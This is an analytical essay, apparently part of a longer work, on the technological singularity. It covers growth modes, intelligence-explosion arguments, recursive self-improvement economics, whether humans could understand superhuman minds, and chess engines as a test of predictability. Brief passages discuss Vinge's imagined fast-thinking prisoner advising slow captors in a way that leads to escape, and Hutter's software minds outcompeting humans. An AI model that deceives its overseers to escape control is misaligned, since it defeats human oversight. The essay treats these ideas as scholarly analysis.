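| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |
| A further jump of similar size | 9 to 16 days | 144 to 246 times |

Hanson's model gives industry a doubling time of 6.3 years. The world economy has never grown that fast, which the model explains by treating the present as a mixture of farming and industry. An economy that doubled every 16 days would grow a thousandfold in just over five months. Human workers take about twenty years to grow up, so most of the labour in such an economy would have to be manufactured. Hanson's main candidate for the cause of such a jump is machine intelligence.

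His other estimates are less extreme. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), an email to the Extropians, starts from a doubling time of 15 years and suggests that the next mode might double in anything from one month to four years. Another of his papers, which a reader quotes on his blog Overcoming Bias, models an economy with machine intelligence and arrives at a doubling time of 18 months. His estimates of the timing also vary. In the email he put the change within about fifty years, but in an essay dated four days earlier he expected it in roughly a century and a half. The range is understandably wide, because the record contains only two earlier jumps and much of the output series consists of guesses about prehistoric population. Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

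It is also unclear whether growth accelerated in steps at all. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* treats it as undisputed that growth has been far faster since the Industrial Revolution than before, but leaves open whether this came from continuous acceleration or from a new mode. If growth followed a hyperbola that reaches infinity in the 2020s, it would be rising steeply by now. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* instead describes growth as roughly constant since 1900, which fits Hanson's steps better. A supporter of the hyperbola can reply that the slowdown is temporary. An essay for Open Philanthropy notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and concludes that nobody can be sure whether this one will.

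Hanson expects a further jump to be enormous but not unknowable, because he explains it with the same economics he uses for the present. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he says that technology determines the demand for capital and human nature determines the supply. In the familiar slow mode, people's impatience to spend limits investment. If a technology offered high enough returns, people would invest nearly everything they could, and growth would then depend on how much wealth the world had. The economy after the jump would still have investors, scarcity and a finite growth rate. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) applies standard social science to a society of copied human brains whose economy doubles about every month.

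This is a good answer to the claim that nothing can be known about such a world, but a growth rate is only one number. A forager who learned that output would one day double every 900 years could not have predicted writing, kings or smallpox from it. Hanson's method also depends on the new minds behaving enough like people for economics to describe them, which is more plausible for copied brains than for the strongly superhuman minds Vinge imagined.

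### Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion

Hanson's modes describe the size of past jumps but don't show that another is coming. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers tried to give a reason to expect one. He used "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. His argument is roughly as follows.

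1. There will be human-level AI within centuries.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ within decades of it.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades of it.
4. There will therefore be AI++ within centuries.

Each step assumes "absent defeaters". Chalmers defined a defeater as anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to build others, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. This condition makes the argument easier to accept but weaker as a forecast, since a successful ban would not refute it.

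The third premise needs the most support. Chalmers based it on what he called the proportionality thesis, the thesis that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose a machine can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and every successor can do the same. The result is an intelligence explosion, in which the 25th generation is nearly ten times as intelligent as the first. But if the gain halves each time, to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, there is no explosion. Each generation still improves on the last, but none will ever be more than about 21% more intelligent than the first.

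Chalmers answered this possibility with the example of Alan Turing. He suggested that Turing's design ability was only fairly slightly greater than an average person's, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person would design nothing important. The example shows that a small advantage can sometimes matter a great deal, but not that the next one will matter as much. Turing also built on the work of earlier mathematicians and had help from engineers.

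### Whether improvements get harder

Yudkowsky put the question in economic terms in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much intelligence a mind gains by using what it already has to improve itself. His main evidence was human evolution. Over several million years, brains grew to three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, though the process of natural selection did not itself improve. Since selection still kept producing worthwhile improvements, he argued, returns cannot have been diminishing sharply. If constant effort produces constant gains, so that d*I*/d*t* = *c*, then growth becomes at least exponential once the mind's own growing intelligence adds to the effort.

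The evolutionary evidence is suggestive but hard to interpret. Larger brains may have become worthwhile because there was more and more culture to learn, in which case accumulated knowledge is part of the explanation. Natural selection had also not come close to any limit on brains, so we can learn little from it about what happens near one.

Hanson had already given the main reply in his contribution to the 1998 symposium. People tend to make the easiest improvements first, so later ones get harder, and a more intelligent designer may need all its extra intelligence just to keep up the earlier pace. The philosopher David Thorstad developed this and other objections in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argued that a claim as unusual as sustained runaway growth needs strong evidence, which Chalmers's thesis does not provide. Research has usually become harder over time. For example,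 the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found in 2020 that doubling computer chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also expects bottlenecks and physical limits, and notes that exponential increases in computing power have often brought only linear improvements, as in weather forecasting.

Bloom's result is strong evidence against growth that sustains itself with a fixed number of researchers. It is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion, in which the number and quality of researchers would grow along with the technology. Chip density kept doubling for decades because firms could hire more engineers. An intelligence explosion would depend on whether machines could supply the extra effort as quickly as the problems became harder.

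Thorstad's point about linear improvement depends partly on the measure used. If a test score rises by the same number of points each year, then a new score defined as e raised to the power of the old one rises by the same percentage each year. This turns linear growth into exponential growth without changing any machine. Intelligence has no natural unit, unlike population, which is counted in people. The best way to avoid this problem is to measure whether more capable systems speed up the work of making the next ones.

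### Could AI software keep improving itself?

Economists often describe research with the equation

d*A*/d*t* = *R*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*),

where *R* is research effort. For AI, *A* can stand for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the same performance takes half as much computing. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and *β* how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth has the exponent *p* = 1 − *β* and gradually slows. If AI systems do the research, doubling *A* lets the same chips run about twice as many of them, so *R* rises with *A*. The exponent becomes 1 + *λ* − *β*, and growth accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β*.

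In 2025, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought estimated the ratio *λ*/*β* at about 1.2, just above the threshold of 1, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They thought it about 60% likely that once AI had fully automated AI research, software improvements would compress more than three years of progress into one. They put the chance of compressing more than ten years into one at only about 20%. So even researchers who take a software explosion seriously think it would most likely be brief compared with a curve that runs to infinity.

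In September 2026, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues asked in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* whether the loop already sustains itself. They multiply three numbers, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1.

- The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
- The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5, measured on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
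- The response of research effort to capability is unknown, so they calculate how large it would have to be. One divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

They then roughly estimate the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. Engineers at Anthropic, which makes both models, have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the gain, so the true figure may be even lower.

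At 9%, the product of the three numbers is just under 0.6. Yudkowsky's comparison with fission suggests chain-reaction arithmetic, in which a reaction with *k* = 0.6 multiplies the effect of outside effort by 2.5 and then dies out. AI would considerably speed up its own development, but progress would still depend on more people and chips.

But the average could easily hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent gain would be about 19% a point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say the returns are probably rising, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. They also admit they have almost no direct evidence for the most important number. Their result is therefore better evidence that the gain per point was not far above the threshold by mid-2026 than that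 it was far below it.

An acceleration might also stop. Suppose that training a model involves two steps that use equal amounts of computing, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step came to need no computing, total efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in programming and mathematics, so an acceleration there might not reach much of the economy. A shortage of chips, data or electricity could also end it.

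The uncertainty also has a mathematical source. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a loop of this kind would most likely either fizzle out or explode, because steady growth requires an exact balance. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* uses the same fact to object to models in which machines replace all human labour. These models predict explosive growth because they assume away the diminishing returns that labour would have caused, and a slightly different exponent would give ordinary growth. The objection is a good reason to distrust a precise forecast of an explosion, but it applies equally to a precise forecast that there will be none. In the population case, the exponent was near 2 for centuries, on von Foerster's figures, and then fell because people changed how they lived.

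### What would be new about another acceleration

A change from slowing growth to self-sustaining acceleration would cross a threshold, and in that sense it would be a difference in kind. But if Hanson is right, humanity has been through changes of growth mode before, each more than a hundredfold. Defenders of the continuity view can fairly say that another one would belong to a known series, and that very fast growth alone would not make the future completely incomprehensible.

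The earlier accelerations, however, all depended on people. Farming and industry needed more workers, and population could grow hyperbolically only while families used their gains to raise more children. The acceleration ended when parents began to want smaller families for their own reasons, though hardly any of them intended to slow the world's growth.

AI researchers that run on chips would restore the link between output and the number of researchers, which parents broke by having fewer children. Extra output could buy more chips, and so more researchers, without depending on families' decisions. This change of mechanism gives the break view a better argument than any date at which a curve becomes infinite. People could still restrain the process by limiting chips, electricity or land, but they would have to do so deliberately, whereas population growth slowed without anyone having to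 agree that it should. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

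## Whether a lesser mind can understand a greater one

People can block a data centre without understanding the programs it would run. Vinge thought they would be unable to understand the minds such programs might become, mainly because he supposed that superhuman minds would be as far beyond us as we are beyond goldfish. If he was right, a singularity would differ from every factory, market and firm so far, because even afterwards no informed person could follow an explanation of it.

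### Goldfish, chimpanzees and fast dogs

According to Wired's *Singular Visionary* (2010), Vinge said in a 1990s interview that everything would be "completely unknowable" once people had made machines more intelligent than themselves. He sometimes compared us with goldfish or chimpanzees, and an article in Reason has another version, in which the future is as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm.

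How much an animal can understand about humans depends on the species. A goldfish can learn that a person brings food, but not much more. Chimpanzees learn far more about us. In 2011 the primatologists Gaku Ohashi and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that wild chimpanzees at Bossou in Guinea could disarm hunters' snares. But no chimpanzee knows about the price of timber or the laws on hunting, which probably affect chimpanzees' survival more than the snares do. Similarly, people might understand much of what superhuman minds did and still miss the decisions that mattered most.

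Vinge's weak superhumanity differs from ordinary human thought only in speed. To show what speed alone could do, Vinge asked readers of *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) to imagine being confined to their houses by captors who thought a million times more slowly than they did. While a prisoner planned for three years, the captors would experience about a minute and a half. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner could think of some "helpful advice" that would also lead to an escape.

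The captors could have had each of the prisoner's thoughts themselves, so they could understand a recording if they played it slowly enough. But they lack the time, because a recording of one week of the captors' time would take them about 19,000 years to watch at that speed.

Strong superhumanity would involve thoughts that humans could not reach however fast their minds ran, just as a dog's mind running at high speed, in Vinge's example, might never reach a human insight. Vinge admitted it was hard to say what strong superhumanity would be like, and added that the result for the dog might be different if someone "cleverly rewired" its mind first.

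The distinction between a fast human-like mind and a strongly superhuman one is less secure than it looks, because the first might become the second by learning to rewire itself. Human and chimpanzee brains consist of much the same kinds of cell and differ largely in size and wiring. Humans confining such a mind could have followed its early thoughts in slow motion, but perhaps not its later ones.

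### Language as a threshold

Hanson criticized the goldfish comparison in his contribution to the 1998 symposium. He doubted that creatures stand on a single scale of intelligence on which each can't understand anything far above it. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought. If so, a goldfish can't explain other goldfish either, and its failure to understand humans is weak evidence of how much more intelligent a mind could be and still be understood by an abstract thinker.

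Hanson (1998), in *Incomprehensible Minds*, thought that humans crossed a threshold when they acquired general language. Theories of language, logic and computation all distinguish sharply between systems that can express a huge range of claims and systems that can express only a few. On this view, what one mind can understand about another depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly at all and how much it knows about minds. Hanson accepted that people are slow and have poor memories, but thought that enough of them, given enough time, could understand "just about anything important". He also admitted to being seduced by the apparent generality of human language.

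Sullivan reached a similar conclusion from computer science. His "very vague thesis" was that all undamaged human beings, and any other sentient creatures, share one area of comprehensibility. He compared a person and a superhuman mind to two computers, one with 4 kilobytes of memory and the other with 16 megabytes, about 4,000 times as much. The second can run programs that would never fit on the first, but the first could do the same calculations given more storage and enough time. Sullivan thought a difference in kind would be like the one between a computer and a wristwatch, and that only faith could support a belief in minds that far above us.

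The physicist David Deutsch developed this idea in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone can explain. He notes that a small change can make a limited system universal. Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers grow, while ten digits and a rule about their position are enough to write any whole number. Deutsch thinks human thought made a similar jump. A superhuman mind could be faster and have more memory than ours, but people could use technology to add both. He also argues that a world with parts beyond all human explanation would be no different, for us, from a world run by magic.

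The comparison with computers does not establish Sullivan and Deutsch's conclusion, because being able to calculate something is not enough to understand it. With enough pencils and paper, a person who knows no Chinese could carry out every multiplication a language model uses to answer a question in Chinese, and get the right answer without understanding a word of it. The philosopher John Searle made this argument about a similar case in 1980. Some very simple systems can also compute anything that a computer can. One of them, Rule 110, is a row of black and white cells, each of which changes colour according to its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Nobody thinks the cells understand their results. Deutsch therefore has to show that people can also turn any calculation into an explanation that makes sense to them. People have often done this, but physicists still disagree about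 what quantum mechanics means, a century after they learned to calculate with it.

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) that human minds may be unable to understand some theories. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never reach that theory. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and people can grasp things that monkeys can't. Since human brains are also products of evolution, McGinn saw no reason to expect them to grasp everything.

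McGinn thought consciousness was an actual case of closure. People know their own experiences by looking inward, but this teaches them nothing about their brain cells, and when they look at a brain they learn how matter is arranged in space without finding any experience there. McGinn believed that some ordinary natural property connects the two, and that neither way of looking could ever give us the concept of it. If he is right, Deutsch is wrong that general language lets us understand everything.

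The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied to McGinn that a monkey can't understand questions about electrons, whereas people can ask about consciousness. This is a good reason to distrust the comparison with monkeys, although people may be able to ask a question without being able to understand the answer. McGinn's evidence is mostly that people have so far failed to explain consciousness. In the early twentieth century, some biologists still mistakenly thought that physics and chemistry could never explain life.

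Deutsch's claim is just as hard to test. If a superhuman mind gave an explanation that no human could follow, the explanation would probably sound like nonsense, and we might blame a fault in the machine. Sullivan acknowledged this difficulty in a corollary to his thesis: "'I' may never know if I'm wrong."

Hanson's argument nevertheless seriously weakens the goldfish comparison, because it gives a reason for the goldfish's failure that does not apply to people. Anyone who expects us to fail needs another reason. Vinge's supporters could answer that there may be a further threshold above language, which we would be as poorly equipped to notice as chimpanzees are to notice grammar. That is possible, but so far computer scientists have found no physically plausible machine that can compute anything an ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory could not.

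### What insects know about people

Finney accepted the comparison with lower animals. In a post that Finney and colleagues reprint, he pointed out that insects probably don't understand anything, so it means little to say that they don't understand us. He thought it made more sense to ask whether an insect's built-in model of the world predicts human behaviour well enough for the insect's purposes. Often it does. A butterfly treats a person as a large animal and a possible threat, and flies away, and some of the people it meets are trying to catch it. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have done very well around humans without predicting anything complicated about them.

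Finney concluded that people might predict a few simple things about superhuman minds without coming close to understanding their thoughts. He suggested that Hanson's reasoning from general principles of selection and evolution might be an example. In the symposium, Bostrom allowed that people might be as unable to imagine what a posthuman's life feels like as goldfish are to imagine ours. But he thought people might still usefully predict much of what posthumans would do, especially if they knew the posthumans' goals.

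Finney's insect example is encouraging partly because he chose fleas and lice, which have lived on people for many thousands of years, giving natural selection time to adjust their behaviour. Steller's sea cow, a large relative of the manatee, had no such chance to adapt. When a shipwrecked expedition found it off Bering Island in 1741, it showed little fear of people, and by 1768 hunters had killed the last known animal. People meeting superhuman minds for the first time would likewise have no inherited experience of them, although they could learn much faster than the sea cow.

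Insects also succeed more as species than as individuals. When people began spraying houses with DDT in the 1940s, huge numbers of houseflies died. Within a few years resistant flies had spread, because the few survivors bred quickly. The flies adapted without understanding what people were doing. A human population could not reasonably hope to adapt in the same way.

### Proofs too long to read

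Hanson and Sullivan both say that people could understand a greater mind given enough time. To estimate how much time that might take, suppose a superhuman mind writes out its reasoning as a proof, in steps so simple that a careful reader can check each one in ten seconds. A person who checked steps for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would check 28.8 million in a forty-year career. A machine writing a million steps a second would produce that many in about 29 seconds.

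More readers would help, as Hanson suggested. Keeping up with this one machine would take about 44 million people working normal hours. Each would know that a few steps were correct, but not what the whole proof was for. Someone would still have to combine their reports, and the same problem would arise if the reports were too long for one person to read.

Some proofs are already too long for a person to read. In 2016 the computer scientists Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled a problem about Pythagorean triples, which are sets of whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5, where 3² + 4² = 5². The problem asks whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. The computer-generated proof takes up about 200 terabytes. A person reading 25 characters a second without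 a break would need roughly 250,000 years to finish it.

The steps in that proof are elementary, and a computer program has checked them. But even someone who lived long enough to read them all might not know why the limit is 7,825, because the proof works through an enormous number of cases with no short idea that explains them together. Following every step is therefore different from understanding the result, and the threshold argument is much more convincing about following steps than about understanding.

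A better concept can often shorten a proof. In *A Curious Inference* (1987), the logician George Boolos gave an argument that is valid in first-order logic, the standard kind, which allows general statements about things but not about their properties. Any ordinary proof of it in that logic would need more symbols than the known universe could hold. In second-order logic, which also allows general statements about properties, the proof takes about a page, and a reader could finish it in an afternoon. A reader limited to first-order logic could follow any step of the long proof but would never reach the end.

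Boolos's example supports both sides. Humans invented the extra concept, and students learn it every year, as Deutsch would expect. But the example also shows that lacking a concept can have the same practical effect as lacking the ability to understand. If a superhuman mind relied on a thousand new concepts and each took a person a month to learn, that person would need 83 years just to learn them, even if every one was comprehensible.

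People can sometimes trust an answer without following the reasoning behind it. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed an audience that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Finding those factors had reportedly taken him three years of Sundays, but anyone who could multiply could check them in a few minutes. Superhuman minds might give us many answers of this kind. A plan for governing a country over the next fifty years would be much harder to check, because no simple calculation could show whether it would work.

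Understanding can also come too late to be useful. An email from the 1998 exchanges, *Re: The Singularity*, describes superintelligences as bigger and faster than people but understandable in principle, and eventually in detail. It compares human observers to an 8086, a computer chip from the 1970s, trying to break codes that a far later chip changes every day. By the time the old chip had broken a code, nobody would be using it. The email's writer still counts this as understanding. In a strict sense it is, but it would be of very little use to someone who hoped to correct the machine's mistakes.

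### Why Vinge preferred "singularity" to "horizon"

In his response to the symposium, Vinge was surprised that the 1998 critics mostly attacked his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. In earlier conversations, people had usually doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a human. He replied to Hanson that he had no "killer argument" and was relying on intuition, but he still supported the strong claim. He was more confident of his milder claim that progress would become qualitatively less understandable.

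He had also become more sympathetic to Hanson's view over the previous five or ten years. He noted that people are unaware of most of what goes on in their own minds, including much of their creativity. A superhuman might have a conscious part that was no deeper than a person's but made decisions using the results of an enormous amount of unconscious work. To us it would seem like someone with extraordinarily good intuition. We could probably hold a conversation with it, though it might be no better at explaining where its ideas came from than a composer is at explaining where a tune came from.

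In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) was largely satisfied with this response. He found it hard to object to the phrase "qualitatively less understandable" and granted that future minds might think in radically different ways. He thought the main remaining disagreement was about timing. Most people would accept that their descendants might be very hard to imagine after a billion years of improvement, but Vinge expected a change of that size within a few years.

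The milder claim is easier to accept because it is much weaker. Quantum mechanics is harder to understand than Newton's physics, but students still learn it. To support the break view, Vinge needed to show that there would be a kind of progress people could not learn to follow even with good teachers, and his only support for this was the intuition behind his strong claim.

Vinge kept to that claim. In an interview with Blaschke, he called the world after a singularity "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side" of it. In the 2008 interview published as *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said he believed more firmly than most people that nobody could see past the event. As a comparison, he said that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon.

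The words "on our side" are compatible with Lorrey's view that the horizon recedes as people become more intelligent. Lorrey thought people would still consider themselves ordinary humans however far they advanced. He believed some people alive in 1998 would already find internet users superhumanly incomprehensible. He expected such gaps to multiply until society contained many groups that could not understand one another.

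Vinge accepted the word "horizon" only for people who became greater than human, because he expected the change to be too large for ordinary mental flexibility, which had been enough for someone who grew up before the telephone to learn to use one. He also thought the change might undermine the idea of a single continuing observer. Computer networks already created and ended processes constantly, and if some of these became as capable as people, it would be hard to say who was approaching the horizon.

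The two men were largely describing different people. Lorrey's horizon recedes only for people who improve, and they can keep understanding the most capable minds only if they improve fast enough. Suppose, for illustration, that a person can understand minds up to twice as capable as their own. The most capable minds start level with that person and double in ability every year, while the person takes two years to double. After two years, the leading minds are four times as capable as at the start and the person is twice as capable, so the person can only just understand them. After four years, the figures are sixteen and four, and the person can no longer understand the leading minds, even though the person's horizon has kept receding as Lorrey said it would.

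Sullivan thought people at the cutting edge would keep up because they would be the ones causing the change. This assumption was reasonable for every earlier change, but it may not hold if machines take over the research.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) imagined ordinary humans watching a society of software minds whose computers keep getting faster. At first the humans could record events and study them in slow motion, though they would fall further and further behind. Later their recording equipment would be too slow, and they could measure only rough statistical properties, as a physicist measures the temperature of a gas without tracking its molecules. Hutter doubted that they would still associate what they saw with intelligence.

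He supported this by arguing that software minds would have good reasons to compress their data, and that perfectly compressed data looks exactly like random noise. This is true for people who intercept the data without knowing the code, but it doesn't show that they couldn't understand the contents. A compressed copy of a children's story also looks like noise, and anyone with the right program can turn it back into the story. If the software minds didn't want to share their decompression program, though, people might never get it.

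The minds inside might notice nothing unusual if faster computers sped up their thoughts and surroundings equally, except that the world outside would appear to slow down. The humans there would seem slower but no less intelligent. Hutter therefore asked whether an intelligence explosion has happened at all if neither side experiences one. He admitted that this picture was a caricature, since a real society of such minds would probably contain faster and slower ones, and the slower ones would surely notice the others pulling ahead.

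Hutter also said that humans could understand what they had recorded if intelligence in general has an upper limit and people are already fairly close to it, as long as their equipment could keep up. Noughts and crosses has such a limit, since a careful child can learn to play perfectly and no superhuman mind could play better. If intelligence is similar, greater minds would differ from us mainly in speed and information, and we could understand them in slow motion. Hutter doubted that people are so close to the limit, but he could not rule it out. Sullivan and Vinge disagreed about much the same question, and nobody has yet found a way to measure how far intelligence could exceed ours.

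So far Hutter had assumed that the software minds used a fixed amount of matter. If they kept building more computers instead, they would soon compete with humans for materials and space. He thought humans could probably only flee, and that eventually even this would fail. Humans would understand that they were losing their land even if they had no idea what the new minds were thinking about.

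## What chess engines show about predicting a stronger mind

Machines have played chess better than any person for about twenty years, and ratings measure the difference. Chess is therefore a small-scale test of Vinge's claim that people could know nothing about a world with superhuman minds in it. Someone losing to a chess program can usually tell that their position is getting worse, even without foreseeing the program's next move.

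### A known result from unknown moves

Vinge first encountered the problem as a writer. He wanted to write about the first human with artificially raised intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't work out what a character smarter than the author would do.

Yudkowsky and others have since named a narrower idea after Vinge. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes it as being less sure of an intelligent agent's exact actions but more sure of their final outcome. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in a match in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could have played as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers played far worse, so they could not have predicted them all. But they knew it would try to win, because they had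 written it to search for winning positions.

A commenter on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* asks whether someone could predict a chess computer's moves by doing its calculations by hand. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, so a person checking one position a second would need more than a thousand years to repeat three minutes of its search. That person would find the right move, but would also have played as well as Deep Blue, so the objection doesn't refute the argument that predicting a stronger player's moves requires playing as well as that player.

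In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict each turn, but he can predict where the drive will end. That prediction depends on knowing where the friend wants to go and trusting the friend to be able to get there.

Uncertainty about an intelligent player's moves differs from uncertainty about dice. Suppose a player assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and a second program, which Arbital calls RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. The player predicts the next move of both programs with the same probabilities, but should expect Deep Blue to do much better. An unlikely move is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, the player has probably missed something.

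This inference is only as reliable as the observer's confidence in the program. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo surprised Lee Sedol with its 37th move in their second game and went on to win. In the fourth game, some of its strange moves were mistakes, and it lost.

A reader of Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) pointed out that an opponent who moves at random is also hard to predict from move to move, and almost certain to lose. Unpredictable moves with a predictable result are therefore not enough to show intelligence. A strong player differs from a random one by predictably reaching the result it was aiming for.

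### How certain the result can be

The Elo rating system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, estimates players' strength from their results. A player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. With a gap of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, so the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. If no game ends in a draw, this is also the stronger player's chance of winning, and the forecast's average Brier score is *E*(1 − *E*).

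| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score | Average Brier score without draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The result of a game becomes easier to predict as the gap in skill between the players grows, but a larger gap doesn't help the weaker player guess the stronger player's moves. A player rated 800 points below an opponent can be nearly certain of losing without being able to predict how the opponent will play. Some moves are easy to guess, such as recapturing a piece, but someone who guessed each move with 90% accuracy would have only about a 1.5% chance of guessing all 40 in a typical game (0.9^40 ≈ 0.015).

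Chess moves are easier to predict when the predictor is stronger than the player. *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling At Chess* (Regan, 2024) describes a model that uses strong programs' evaluations to give each legal move a probability. The model can estimate how often an honest player of a given strength would find the best move, so a player who finds it much more often looks suspicious.

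The best chess programs are rated very roughly 800 points above the best human players, but the two rating scales are only loosely comparable because the groups rarely play each other. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity*, Kasparov says he doesn't think top players compete against machines any more: "It's useless because you know the outcome."

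Ratings summarise past games, so they can mislead when the weaker side tries something new. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against a program that normally outplays professionals, using a strategy that another program had found. Anyone who is nearly certain of the result is therefore assuming that nobody has found a serious flaw in the stronger player.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

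A chess move that nobody predicted may still make sense to someone who studies it afterwards. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that had learned chess only by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) had nevertheless found many human chess concepts in the program's neural network. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that people did not already have.

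AlphaZero's network turns each position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a set of weights, one for each number. To find such a set, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with sequences it had considered and rejected. They looked for weights *v* that satisfied

*v* · *z*(preferred) ≥ *v* · *z*(rejected)

at every step, where *z* is the list for the position and the dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. They reversed the inequality for plans that seemed to avoid something. They also favoured weights that were mostly zero, so as to leave out irrelevant numbers.

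For example, suppose the list has three numbers, (2, 5, 1) for the preferred sequence and (2, 3, 4) for the rejected one. The weights (0, 1, 0) give totals of 5 and 3, so the second number may measure something that made the preferred sequence better.

The researchers searched for concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. They then tried to teach each candidate concept to an earlier version that seldom chose the right moves in such positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Finally, they compared positions from AlphaZero's games and human games, and rejected 27.1% of the remaining concepts because these did not fit AlphaZero's games consistently better than human games.

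The four grandmasters in the human test were Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper. Each player first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred moves in those puzzles, without any description of the concepts, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

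| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. In one of the first puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to attack a knight, which provoked the opponent to push a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the same square. The pushed pawn weakened the opponent's king so much that in one line of play AlphaZero could profitably give up its queen for a bishop and a knight. The grandmaster missed the idea, but called it "clever" on seeing it and could partly explain it. On new puzzles for the same concept, this player's score rose from zero out of four to two.

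This gives some support to Hanson's view that people can learn from minds more capable than their own. The grandmasters picked up some of AlphaZero's skill from a few examples, even though the researchers had difficulty putting the concepts into words. But the grandmasters still missed more than half of the moves after studying the examples.

Four grandmasters are too few to settle much. Their performance improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call the average improvement statistically significant, but if each of the ten concepts that changed had been equally likely to go up or down, eight or more would have gone up about 5% of the time by chance. The researchers also acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves. They compared the concept puzzles with randomly chosen positions when they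 taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, but not when they taught the grandmasters.

The study also provides little evidence about minds far above ours. Its pupils were among the best players in the world, and Schut and colleagues chose them partly because the new concepts might be only just beyond their reach. They also kept only concepts that another program could learn. Many of the rejected candidates may have been familiar ideas or quirks of a single position, but because of this selection, the study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge a person could never learn.

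### Predicting the future from a superintelligence's values

Predicting a stronger mind is unusually easy in chess, because the rules never change and everyone knows that both sides want to win. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a beginner can't imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. Outside chess, a superhuman mind might use methods that nobody had thought of as options.

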